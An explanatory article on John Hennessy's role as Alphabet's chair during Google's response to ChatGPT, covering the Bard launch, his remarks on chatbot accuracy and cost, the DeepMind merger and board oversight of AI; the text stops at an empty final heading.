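# John Hennessy as chair of Alphabet during Google's turn to generative AI

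## Hennessy's position at Alphabet and Google's situation after ChatGPT

John L. Hennessy is an American computer scientist who has chaired the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, since January 2018. He was chair when OpenAI, a San Francisco AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and throughout Google's response. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict and produce language from huge amounts of text. It brought generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content on request, to a mass public. It also looked like a rival to Google's search engine, which earned most of the company's money.

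Hennessy's role in Google's response to ChatGPT is harder to determine than his title suggests. The chair of the board is not the chief executive, and two shareholders who together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes can decide whether the chair keeps his seat.

### From chip design to the boardroom

Hennessy's field is computer architecture, the design of processors and the instructions they carry out. He is more expert in the hardware that runs AI than in AI itself. He helped bring to market the reduced instruction set computer, or RISC, a processor that uses a small set of simple instructions instead of a large set of elaborate ones. In 1984 he co-founded Mips Computer Systems, a semiconductor company that went public in 1989. Silicon Graphics bought it in 1992 for a little over $400 million (Vanian, 2018, *Alphabet Names John L. Hennessy As Executive Chairman*). Hennessy also co-founded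 the technology company Atheros Communications, and he holds the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science.

Hennessy chaired the computer science department at Stanford University and served as dean of engineering, then as president from September 2000 to August 2016. He is still a professor there. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, both have master's degrees in computer science from Stanford.

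Hennessy joined Google's board in April 2004, the year the company went public. From April 2007 he was its lead independent director, the senior outside director while an insider, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, chaired the board. Schmidt announced in December 2017 that he would step down after 17 years as chairman, and Hennessy took over the next month. Hennessy had been chair for nearly two years when Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, succeeded Larry Page as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019.

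Vanian's headline wrongly called Hennessy "executive chairman", the title that Schmidt had used. An executive chairman helps run the business, but Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sends shareholders before they vote, describes Hennessy as "non-executive Chair". His pay fits that description. In July 2025 Alphabet paid him $100,000 in cash and $500,000 in stock units for a year's service, including an extra $175,000 for chairing the board.

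### What the chair does

Alphabet separates the roles of chair and chief executive. Its *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, last revised in January 2026, bar the board from choosing as chair anyone who works for the company or has done so in the past three years, unless two-thirds of the disinterested directors approve. Under the guidelines, the board oversees management, evaluates strategy and selects the chief executive. Its duties also cover the risks that come with strategy and "product innovation", a category broad enough to include a decision to release a chatbot or hold one back. But overseeing such a decision is different from making it. Management runs the company day to day, and the board met eight times in 2025.

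As chair, Hennessy has some powers that the other directors lack. He develops the board's agendas, so he influences which subjects get the directors' time. He also leads the executive sessions that the independent directors hold alongside every regular board meeting. Pichai, Page and Brin don't attend these sessions because they don't count as independent. The other seven directors can therefore discuss Pichai's performance as chief executive, or the founders, without the three present.

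Hennessy also heads the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee, whose only other member is the Nobel laureate chemist Frances Arnold. The committee recommends candidates for the board, oversees the evaluation of the board and management, and can recommend that a director leave. It also evaluates shareholder proposals, which investors put to a vote at the annual meeting. There were ten in 2026, and the board advised shareholders to reject them all. Hennessy is not on the Executive Committee, which consists of Page, Brin and Pichai and can act on certain high-level business and strategic matters. That committee held no meetings in 2025.

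Two other provisions in the guidelines affect how to read Hennessy's public remarks. The board believes that "management speaks for the company". The chair is the board's liaison with shareholders, and Alphabet expects directors to coordinate with management when they talk to other outside groups. Directors must also keep the board's deliberations confidential. Hennessy is also a working academic who gives invited talks about technology, and what he says in them is not automatically company policy and does not reveal what the board discussed.

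Hennessy describes the job modestly. In The Stanford Review's *The Review Interviews President Emeritus John Hennessy*, a student interviewer's first question credited him with having led both Stanford and Alphabet. Hennessy corrected the premise before answering, saying "the management team really leads the company. I just help". The interview took place in late 2025 or later, so he was not deflecting blame for a recent chatbot embarrassment. His remark about who runs Alphabet matches the company's documents, but "I just help" understates his formal position. The board can replace the chief executive, which is more power than an adviser has, and Hennessy sets its agenda.

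### Who holds the votes

The larger limit on the chair's power comes from Alphabet's shareholders. Class A shares trade on the stock market and carry one vote each. Insiders own almost all of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and do not trade. Class C shares trade but carry no votes, and Alphabet uses them to pay its employees and outside directors, including Hennessy.

| Class | Votes per share | Shares outstanding, April 2026 | Share of all votes |
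|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5.82 billion | 41.1% |
| B | 10 | 0.84 billion | 58.9% |
| C | 0 | 5.46 billion | 0% |

As of April 6, 2026, Page held 27.4% of Alphabet's total voting power and Brin 25.3%, according to the 2026 proxy statement. Together they had 52.7% of the votes with about 11% of the voting shares. Hennessy's trust held 20,624 Class A shares, or roughly one vote in every 690,000. The $80 billion equity raise that Alphabet proposed on June 1 could dilute the founders a little if it includes voting shares. *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* (Kahn, 2023) described the two as having majority control in the summer after ChatGPT appeared.

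Every director stands for election each year and needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting. Shareholders can also remove a director without cause. So if Page and Brin vote together, they can decide by themselves whether Hennessy stays on the board.

Hennessy counts as an independent director because he passes the stock exchange's tests for having no disqualifying tie to the company, but those tests don't consider whose votes elected him. He is well placed to challenge Pichai, at least while the founders don't object, but he could not hold out for long against a policy both founders were determined to pursue. Any chair of Alphabet would face the same constraint. This isn't evidence that the founders direct him, and neither has a majority of the votes alone, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders' votes would decide the outcome.

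In 2026 a pension plan run by NorthStar Asset Management asked Alphabet, as shareholders had the year before, for a plan to give each share one vote, phased in over about seven years. Alphabet replied that the existing structure protects it from short-term pressure and lets it make large, slow bets, such as its "pioneering work in AI". It also said that Hennessy, as independent chair, helps hold management accountable. The first argument is serious, because AI research took many years to produce returns and a company with nervous shareholders might have cut it. The second is weaker, because the complaint is about the founders' control and the founders can remove Hennessy.

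The proposal got 31.1% of the vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis from a vendor of securities filings data, estimates support at 95.9% excluding Class B votes. The same calculation lowers Hennessy's own result from 85% to 53.8%. Alphabet does not publish votes by class, so both estimates assume that every Class B share was voted with the board.

Hennessy's 85% was the lowest score of the ten directors, and Arnold's, at just under 90%, was the second lowest. Outside investors who dislike the share structure may have voted against these two because they sit on the Governance Committee, which reviews it. This is a guess, since ballots don't record reasons, but it seems likelier than the vendor's explanation that directors lose more votes the longer they serve. Brin has been on the board since 1998 and got 98%, while Arnold joined only in 2019.

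### The alarm at Google

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Carpenter (2022), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*, reported that it had more than a million users by December 5. People used it to write computer code and college essays, or to answer questions in the voice of a pirate. Within two months it had 100 million users.

Google researchers invented the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and by 2021 the company had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had not released. ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, which brought in more than $160 billion in 2022, about 60% of Alphabet's revenue, nearly all of it from advertisers. A chatbot gives a single answer in prose, which leaves fewer places for advertisements than a page of search results, and a user who already has the answer has less reason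 to click on anything.

Even if Google could build the better chatbot, it might therefore earn less from every question that moved from the results page to a conversation. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, did not have this worry. Its search engine, Bing, had never held more than about 3% of the market, so Microsoft had little to lose by experimenting with a format that might be bad for search advertising. Kahn also heard from former Google employees who blamed the company's culture. They said that years of easy advertising income had made it slow, and that the red tape around even a small product change was "mind-boggling". Former employees are not the most neutral judges of a company, but five of them made much the same criticism, either to Kahn or in public writing.

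Investors were nervous too. Alphabet's shares fell 12% between ChatGPT's release and New Year's Day, although share prices move for many reasons, so the fall does not measure the threat from ChatGPT alone. The worst fears have not come true so far. *In Google vs LLM battle for search dominance, the consumer will win* (2025), from the Swiss business school IMD, found that Google's share of the search market fell below 90% in late 2024 for the first time since 2015, but its revenue from search and related services was still growing by 14.5% a year in the third quarter of 2025.

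Accounts of what happened inside the company that month come mainly from *The New York Times*. *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022), published on December 21, relayed the newspaper's report that Google's leadership had declared a "code red" and that one executive considered the response to chatbots make or break for the company. Employees had also raised concerns about ChatGPT at an all-hands meeting. Pichai later told a *Times* podcast that he had never issued a code red, but agreed that he had been "asking teams to move with urgency". In both accounts the chief executive pushed his staff to hurry, but they differ over whether there was a formal declaration. The phrase "code red" appears in most later histories of the period, but the many articles that repeat it draw on the same reporting, so they do little to settle the question.

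Pichai also turned to the founders, Page and Brin, who had given up their executive posts in December 2019 but were still directors. Since then they had mostly worked on the company's long-shot projects. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*, again following the *Times*, reports that Pichai held meetings on AI strategy in December and asked the two for help. SlashGear's *Google Taps Co-Founders Larry Page And Sergey Brin In AI Push* reports that they met senior staff several times, reviewed the strategy and outlined plans to put more AI into search. Brin reportedly helped to write code.

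Outsiders took the founders' return as a sign of trouble. D. Sivakumar, a former Google research director, called it a "moment of significant vulnerability" for the company in the *Times* story that Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2023) excerpted. Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, said Page and Brin were computer scientists who were excited by the technology, and the two explanations could both be true.

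Page and Brin sat on the board that Hennessy chaired, but Pichai called them into working meetings with Google's executives, where they took part as technologists, though they also controlled the company's votes. He could therefore get advice from the two people whose opinions counted most without going through the board or its chair. The board may well have discussed ChatGPT that winter too, with Hennessy presiding, but its deliberations are confidential, and the newspapers' sources described the working meetings.

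## February 2023: why Google had held back its chatbot

Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, on February 6, 2023. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) described it as an experimental chatbot that ran on a small version of LaMDA. "Trusted testers" would try it first, and the public would get it in the following weeks. Pichai promised that its answers would meet "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness".

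Bard fell short of that standard within two days. In a promotional clip on Twitter, a user asked which discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. Bard said, among other things, that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A European telescope had done that in 2004. Reuters reported the error on February 8, just before Google presented its plans for AI in search at an event in Paris. Microsoft had demonstrated a version of Bing with ChatGPT's technology the day before.

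Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day, although news stories put the fall anywhere from 7% to more than 10%. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger reported a drop of as much as 9% during trading. In *Google shares lose $100 billion after company’s AI chatbot makes an error*, Thorbecke reported a 7.7% fall for the whole day. The stories that give 9% for the day probably mistook the low point for the close. The telescope error was disappointing, and so was the Paris presentation, which left out how and when Bard would become part of Google's search engine.

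Five days later, on February 13, Axios journalist Kia Kokalitcheva interviewed Hennessy on stage at the TechSurge summit in Mountain View, California. The venture capital firm Celesta Capital hosted the summit. Hennessy would not comment on how the public had received Bard, but he explained why Google had not released such a chatbot earlier.

### Hennessy's explanation

There are three main records of what he said. Celesta Capital, the host, published a partial transcript in *Tech Trend Outlook* (2023). SiliconANGLE's *‘Salad shooter’* (2023) reports on the event, as does a CNBC article that Newsio reposted. The transcript lacks the newsworthy remarks about Google's hesitation, so their wording comes from the news reports. SiliconANGLE and CNBC give the central quotation in identical words, which suggests it is accurate.

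Hennessy's starting point was that ChatGPT was "confident even when it's wrong" and that systems like it can't determine whether their answers are right. A large language model writes a reply by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and a likely sentence can be false.

Chatbots also sometimes produce abusive or hateful text, and Hennessy objected to releasing a system that "says wrong things or sometimes says toxic things". He also thought the industry had to consider what its products did to democracy and to people's ability to live together. He told CNBC that in his day anyone who sent spam became a social pariah, and that he now got ten spam messages for every real one.

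For these reasons, Hennessy said, Google had been "hesitant to productize" the technology, but he added that "as a demonstration vehicle, it's a great piece of technology". A demonstration only has to show that something is possible, not that people can rely on it, so on this view Google could refuse to sell a chatbot and still show one to testers without contradicting itself.

CNBC took the remark about a demonstration to be about Bard. In the transcript, Hennessy uses similar words about chat applications in general, just after a question about ChatGPT: "Part of it is just a demo to show that this capability exists". He seems to have thought of ChatGPT as a demonstration too, despite its huge audience.

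Hennessy also introduced his account of Google's reasons with "I think". As chair, he could have known those reasons firsthand, but he spoke as if interpreting other people's decision. It is not publicly known whether the board ever discussed holding LaMDA back.

Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic technology and worked for Google as its "chief internet evangelist", was much harsher at the same summit. ChatGPT had written a biography of him that was full of errors. He compared the chatbot to a "salad shooter", a kitchen gadget that slices vegetables into a bowl, because it mixed facts together indiscriminately. When someone asked what generative AI might be good for besides fiction, he replied, "Snake oil". According to *‘Father of the internet’ Vint Cerf tells investors to think* (Prakash, 2023), Cerf urged investors not to back chatbots just because the subject was hot, and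 he included "Google's version" in his criticism.

Analyst Greg Sterling commented on Cerf's speech in TechNewsWorld's *‘Father of Internet’ Warns Sinking Money Into Cool AI May Be Uncool*. He expected market pressure to "outweigh ethical restraint". Google opened Bard to the public five weeks after the summit.

### The remedies and the cost

Hennessy thought engineers could fix much of this. They could train models on a more heavily curated part of the web than OpenAI had used, and add more guardrails. They could also build narrower systems for particular tasks "rather than try to build one system that does everything", and this would cut costs too.

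Meanwhile, people could use AI as an "amplifier" of human ability. Someone who needs a picture, a slide or a paragraph can have AI produce an imperfect draft and then improve it. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable tool because a person checks the result. It works less well for search because people who look up a fact usually don't know the answer and would struggle to notice a mistake.

The advice about narrower systems has held up less well. Google went on to build Gemini, a family of general models that handle text, images and other media, and Pichai said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026 that "one common technology" could speed up Search, YouTube, the cloud business and the self-driving cars. Hennessy was closer to right about cost. Pichai estimates that the cheaper "Flash" versions of Gemini have about 90% of the capability of the larger ones, though these are smaller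 general models rather than specialized ones.

Later that month, Hennessy told Reuters that he estimated an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. The Philippine site Inquirer Business republished the Reuters story the same month. The expense comes from inference, the computation a model performs each time it answers. A traditional search engine looks up results in an index it has built in advance, while a language model generates every reply afresh on expensive chips.

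The bank Morgan Stanley estimated that Google handled 3.3 trillion searches in 2022 at about a fifth of a cent each, a total of roughly $6.6 billion. At Hennessy's multiple of ten, a chatbot's answer would cost about two cents. Answering half of those searches that way would have raised Google's costs by some $30 billion, half of Alphabet's annual profit. Morgan Stanley itself forecast an increase of only $6 billion for the same half, but it assumed 50-word answers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated $3 billion, partly because Google designs its own processors. Hennessy's multiple was therefore at the high end of the estimates, at least for short answers.

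Hennessy called inference costs "a couple year problem at worst", and that looks about right. Fifteen months later, in May 2024, Google put AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of its search results. PPC Land reports that they reach 1.5 billion users in more than 150 countries, which would have been very hard to justify at two cents an answer. Even so, Pichai said in 2026 that Alphabet's annual capital expenditure had risen from $30 billion to about $180 billion, though that money also pays for training models and serving cloud customers.

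### Two forecasts

CNBC and SiliconANGLE reported Hennessy's short-range forecast differently. According to CNBC, he thought generative AI was one to two years away from being truly useful to the broader public. According to SiliconANGLE, he said that useful business applications could arrive in a year or two, but that the technology needed more guardrails before it was ready for mainstream use. SiliconANGLE's version is more cautious about public use, and the partial transcript doesn't settle which is closer to his words. In either case, Neowin's headline, *Even Alphabet's chairman thinks ChatGPT-like chatbots are a long ways away*, overstated his pessimism, because he was talking about a year or two and had just said that he had never seen a technology move so fast.

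The forecast was good on timing if "useful" means that ordinary people regularly get something out of the technology, but too optimistic if it means that people can rely on the answers without checking them. AI Overviews arrived inside the window, and many ChatGPT users would have said in February 2023 that the technology was already useful. People used the products even though the flaw that Hennessy put first remained after both years had passed. In November 2025, Tubefilter (2025) quoted Pichai telling users not to "blindly trust everything" chatbots say.

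His other forecast concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. According to the transcript, he said "some of us" had thought it was 40 or 50 years away, but "everybody's horizon has moved in by probably 10 or 20 years". Subtracting those 10 or 20 years from the earlier estimates puts AGI 20 to 40 years away, between 2043 and 2063.

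SiliconANGLE reported the same figures for "the singularity", which it defined as the time when AI exceeds human intelligence, a stronger condition than matching it. It also presented the shorter timeline as Hennessy's own prediction, but in the transcript he is describing how opinion in his field had shifted.

The forecast for 2043 cannot be tested yet, but it already looks slow compared with what AI researchers now expect. Elad Gil, an investor who joined Pichai's 2026 podcast interview, said that researchers at rival laboratories thought Google was less convinced than they were that AGI was "right around the corner". Pichai disagreed with that view of Google and said the difference was largely semantic.

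Hennessy explained the shift as many people did at the time, saying that each jump in model size seemed to bring new abilities and that nobody knew where this would level off. But in a December 2025 talk, recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Sergey Brin said that better algorithms had contributed more than additional computing power over the previous decade.

### Was caution the real reason?

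Much of the press treated Hennessy's remark as an admission. Coleman, in *Google didn't believe Bard AI was 'really ready' for a product yet*, wrote that he had "admitted" the technology wasn't ready. Jeong's headline, *Alphabet Chairman "Google Bard Hastily Released to Showcase Technology Similar to ChatGPT"*, went further by attributing to him the claim that the release was hasty, though the article contains no quotation in which he says so. ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* used his remark to support a broader argument that Google had set aside its safety principles to get ahead of Microsoft.

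Hennessy never said that Google had rushed Bard, but the inference isn't unreasonable. If Google had thought the technology wasn't ready and then showed it anyway, it may have done so for some reason other than the technology having become ready.

SiliconANGLE raised a different suspicion, that two men with ties to Google had an obvious interest in doubting a rival's product. This fits Hennessy only loosely, since he praised ChatGPT's command of language and the faults he listed were also Bard's. But his explanation did help Alphabet by making its lateness look principled. Google's actions before November 2022, when it had no lateness to excuse, are therefore the best test of his explanation.

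*The Wall Street Journal* recounted that history in a story also available from Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, built the chatbot that became LaMDA and pressed the company for years to let outsiders use it. Around 2020 their team proposed a limited release. Google's leadership refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project at the time. De Freitas and Shazeer later tried and failed to get a public demonstration through Google Assistant, and they left in 2021 to found a startup.

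According to Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired, the company again considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. He said it decided against the release after his conclusion that the system was sentient caused a controversy inside the company. After ChatGPT appeared but before Bard did, Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, told a staff meeting that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", Entrepreneur reported.

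Pichai said in 2026 that Google had given the public limited access to LaMDA in 2022 through an app named AI Test Kitchen. The company didn't have a complete version that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people rate a model's replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The version Pichai saw was "a lot more toxic", and he said Google couldn't possibly have released it then. He added that years of measuring the quality of search results had given Google "a higher bar, maybe" than others.

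This account closely matches what Hennessy said three years earlier, but the two aren't independent. CNBC noted that Hennessy's remark about wrong and toxic output echoed what Pichai had told employees in December 2022. Both men may have been right, but they may also have been repeating the company's standard explanation. Nemade's account supports that explanation better because he had left the chatbot project in 2020 and had less reason to flatter Google.

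Brin gave the least flattering account in December 2025. He said that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", which supports Hennessy's explanation. But he also said that the company "messed up" by not taking its own invention seriously enough and by investing too little in the computing power to scale it up. Caution about releasing a product doesn't explain a failure to invest in it. Pichai also said that Google may have missed a signal that OpenAI could see in its models' improvement at writing computer code, where the jumps between versions were larger than in ordinary language. Hennessy's explanation did not account for such misjudgments.

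The public launch of Bard on March 21, 2023 is harder to reconcile with his argument. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) warned users that models like Bard's can present false information confidently, and gave the example of a plant that Bard had misnamed. A Bloomberg investigation, *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023), found that one employee who tested Bard before the launch had called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would lead to a crash. In an April television interview, excerpted in Murray (2023), Pichai acknowledged that nobody in the field had solved the problem of invented answers.

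The first of the two flaws Hennessy had named was still there when Google released Bard. As precautions, Google called Bard an experiment, limited the length of conversations, opened it first in the United States and Britain, and added a button for checking answers with an ordinary search. This was close to the "demonstration vehicle" Hennessy had described. But the biggest change since 2020 was that waiting had become riskier, because a competitor now had the users.

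Google's concern for safety is difficult to separate from its concern for quality or revenue, because a chatbot that invents answers threatens all three. Fortune (2023) quoted an analyst, Dexter Thillien, as saying that a wrong answer is "not great for a search engine". Only a few of Google's decisions help distinguish these motives. A limited release in 2020 would have put little advertising at risk, so Google's refusal suggests concern for safety or reputation. By March 2023, Google still had reason to wait because of accuracy, but it gave more weight to competition and launched Bard. Keeping Bard on a separate website protected both the quality of Google's search results and the advertisements beside them, so concern for either could explain that choice.

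The *Journal*'s sources, who included current and former employees, said executives feared that a public demonstration could harm Google's reputation and its search advertising. Hennessy spoke of accuracy and toxicity, and of cost in his Reuters interview, but he does not mention the advertising business in any of these reports.

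## The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind, and how the board oversees AI

On April 20, 2023, a month after Google opened Bard to the public, Pichai announced that the company would combine its two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, under the name Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes their different reputations. DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought in 2014, had a record of research breakthroughs, including AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go better than any human, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. People inside Google tended to think its work might have no direct use in the company's products. Google Brain was a team in Google Research, the division that had produced the transformer.

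Pichai wrote that a single team backed by Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Alphabet had already begun to integrate DeepMind more closely. It had grouped the laboratory with its "Other Bets", the investments with less immediate impact, but in February 2023 it announced that it would count DeepMind's costs as corporate costs because Alphabet's other businesses were using the technology.

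Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, became chief executive of the merged laboratory. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became Google's chief scientist and reported to Pichai. Two people familiar with the change told Alba and Love that Dean would no longer manage large teams. James Manyika, a Google executive, took over what remained of Google Research, including its work on privacy, quantum computing and responsible AI.

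This arrangement lasted a little over three years. Pichai and Hassabis announced a new one on August 5, 2026, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind for a chairman role and became Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took charge of it and reports to Pichai. Dean left after 27 years to start a company, in which Google is investing. Alphabet's shares fell more than 4% that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). Hassabis's chairman role is separate from Hennessy's, and Hassabis was not among the ten directors shareholders had elected in June.

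Hennessy and the board do not appear in Alba and Love's account of the merger, which attributes the announcement and the reasons for it to Pichai. Their absence doesn't show whether Hennessy favored the merger, opposed it or had much to do with it. Google already owned both laboratories, so the board had no acquisition to consider, and reorganizing research teams is ordinary work for management. The board appoints Alphabet's executive officers, but Alphabet listed only five in April 2026, and Hassabis, who was then running Google DeepMind, was not among them. The board oversees strategy and may have discussed the merger at length, but any such discussion has stayed private.

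### A committee that began with a lawsuit

When Google Brain and DeepMind merged, the Audit and Compliance Committee of Alphabet's board oversaw the company's legal and regulatory risks as well as its accounts. The board split these duties between two committees in October 2025. A new Risk and Compliance Committee took on the main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The old committee, renamed the Audit Committee, kept financial matters and the reliability of Alphabet's infrastructure.

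In a signed letter at the front of the April 2026 proxy statement, Hennessy told shareholders that the change reflected the board's "commitment to robust oversight". He also linked it to AI, writing that the updated committee charters would strengthen risk management as the board evaluated "the unique issues posed by emerging technology". He said the board was "actively engaged with management" in overseeing responsible AI development. He did not mention that Alphabet had agreed to create the committee to settle a lawsuit in which he was a defendant.

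Two public pension funds, from Detroit and Bucks County, had brought the case in December 2021 as a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue a company's directors or executives on the company's behalf. The funds alleged that for more than a decade Alphabet's board and senior executives had failed to deal with the risk that Google was breaking antitrust law in search, advertising and its app store. Scott+Scott, the law firm that represented them, set out the history in its *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025). The two sides agreed on the main terms on April 9, 2025, and Alphabet's board approved them about a week later.

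Besides creating the committee, Alphabet promised to spend at least $500 million over ten years on compliance. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the company would also set up a committee of senior vice presidents to handle regulatory issues. Judge Rita Lin entered the final judgment on October 22, 2025, the same month the board established its new committee. According to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025), the court can still enforce the settlement.

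At a hearing on July 8, 2025, Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, told Lin that "the committee is a hundred percent this lawsuit" and that he did not believe the company would have agreed to it without the suit. He said the committee had been "the biggest fight" in the negotiations, bigger than the money (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2025).

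Feldman had a reason to exaggerate, because he wanted Lin to approve the settlement and she had just questioned whether the lawsuit deserved credit for reforms that Alphabet had begun years earlier. But his firm had given a similar account in writing a week before the hearing. In Freshfields' *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), Hennessy and the other defendants told the court that the committee did not yet exist and that the settlement would require Alphabet to restructure its board governance to create it.

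Hennessy's letter therefore correctly stated that the board established the committee, but it misled shareholders about why. Someone else may have drafted the letter, but Hennessy signed it. He also chaired the board that had approved the settlement a year earlier, so he almost certainly knew the committee's origin.

The pension funds said they had wanted reforms that would cover Google's use of AI in its main services as well as past misconduct. They worried that Google could use its dominance in search to favor its own AI products. Feldman said that most of the $500 million might go to complying with European AI regulation within two years. But AI was an addition to an antitrust case. The harms the funds and Feldman had in mind were mostly legal, and dangerous advice from a chatbot was not a reason for the suit.

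The committee was also a more distinctive concession than the money. Feldman told Lin that Alphabet had spent $11 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024 on the closest existing program, a company-wide compliance effort called RegReady. At the 2024 rate, Alphabet would reach the promised $500 million in about six and a half years. Lin compared this kind of promise to guaranteeing her teenage son a $15 allowance when he already got $20. Feldman replied that he expected the company to spend the money well before the ten-year limit, and that RegReady did not cover everything Alphabet spent on compliance.

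Lin saw "real value" in the committee. She noted, though, that it did not directly address the central allegation in the case, that insiders had captured the board, and she found it hard to imagine a reform that would.

### Who sits on it

Roger Ferguson, an economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, chairs the three-member Risk and Compliance Committee. The other members are Marty Chávez, a former chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs who has a degree in computer science, and Robin Washington, the president and chief operating and financial officer of the software company Salesforce.

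The same three people make up the Audit Committee, which Ferguson also chairs. This weakens one of the main arguments for the reform, Scott+Scott's complaint that compliance was "competing for attention" with accounting under the old arrangement. A second committee gives compliance its own meetings and agenda, but the directors have no more time than before, and the Audit Committee alone met 13 times in 2025.

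The new committee existed for less than three months of that year and met once. Its formal powers are considerable. It can investigate whatever it thinks necessary, with full access to Alphabet's records and employees, and hire outside advisers without asking management. But most of what it learns will probably come from management, including a council of senior executives who all report to Pichai.

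Three directors with backgrounds in finance serve on the Alphabet committee that oversees legal and operational risk. The board's two academic scientists, Hennessy and Frances Arnold, whose laboratory uses AI to design enzymes, make up the Governance Committee. Neither is on the risk committee, although Alphabet's committee meetings are open to all directors. Experience in finance suits a committee that came out of an antitrust case, but it is a less obvious fit for judging whether a new model is safe to release, if that question ever reaches the committee.

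### Should a charter mention AI?

The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian organization, filed a proposal for Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan. SHARE asked the board to amend the charter that sets out the Audit Committee's responsibilities. Under the amendment, the committee would formally oversee how Alphabet develops and deploys AI, including the risks to human rights, and would discuss significant matters with the full board.

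In its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), SHARE told other investors that Alphabet's capital expenditure, most of it on technical infrastructure, had risen from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025, yet no board committee had a formal duty to oversee AI. It argued that spreading the job over several committees "diffuses accountability". Without a named committee, it said, shareholders could not be sure that anyone was monitoring the risks systematically, or that there was a set procedure for reporting a serious problem with an AI system to the board.

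But in October 2025 the board also removed oversight of civil and human rights from the audit committee's charter, where it had been since 2020, and did not add it to the new committee's charter. Hennessy presented these "committee charter updates" in his letter as strengthening the company's risk management, without mentioning the deletion.

SHARE linked this to a change in Google's AI Principles, the public rules the company first issued in 2018. SHARE said that in 2025 Google dropped a commitment not to pursue AI technologies likely to cause overall harm, including weapons and surveillance that violate international norms. It asked whether the board had known about the change and what it planned to do about the resulting risks. Alphabet's reply to the proposal, published five days before SHARE's notice, cited the 2018 principles as a sign of the company's openness and did not discuss the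 change. It is not publicly known whether the directors reviewed the change in advance.

The board's main answer was that all ten directors already oversee AI. It said the full board discusses AI strategy "regularly and extensively". The Risk and Compliance Committee handles AI-related risks "as needed", the Audit Committee oversees infrastructure, and the Compensation Committee deals with AI talent. The board argued that because AI affects so many parts of the business, from privacy to child safety, the committees need broad charters to stay "nimble and flexible" as risks change. It also cited its own technical expertise.

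Under SHARE's proposal, the committee would have reported to the full board, which would have kept final responsibility for AI. There is a good argument against handing AI to three directors, since it is now close to being Alphabet's whole strategy, but SHARE did not ask for that. A charter can also name AI without listing every risk, so the board would have lost little flexibility.

Another drawback of having the full board oversee AI is that it includes Pichai, whose decisions it is supposed to check, and the two founders. SHARE did not press this point. The Audit and Risk committees, by contrast, consist entirely of independent directors. The executive sessions that Hennessy leads also exclude Pichai and the founders, but no public document requires the independent directors to discuss AI there.

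The board's position also gives Hennessy, who sets the full board's agenda, a larger role in AI oversight than the proposal would have. The proposal would have moved the detailed work to the Audit Committee, under Ferguson. There is no sign that this influenced the board's answer, but Hennessy had at least a formal part in preparing it, because his Governance Committee evaluates shareholder proposals.

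SHARE named Microsoft and Meta as companies whose committee charters cover responsible or generative AI. It also cited research by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, which found that 63% of S&P 100 companies assign AI to a particular committee. In the same firm's survey, almost half of US investors, but not a majority, thought a charter or similar document should set out the board's role.

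SHARE used the antitrust settlement as a warning about the consequences of poor oversight. The case is an awkward example because Alphabet already had a committee responsible for legal and regulatory risk during the years in question, and the pension funds alleged that the board had failed anyway. Giving a committee formal responsibility makes it clearer who is accountable, but it doesn't ensure that directors ask hard questions. An AI decision that the board had delayed or changed would have been the most persuasive evidence for either side, but Alphabet's reply to the proposal did not offer one.

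SHARE said Alphabet's reply to the proposal made clear, for the first time since the restructuring, which parts of the board oversee AI.

### The votes

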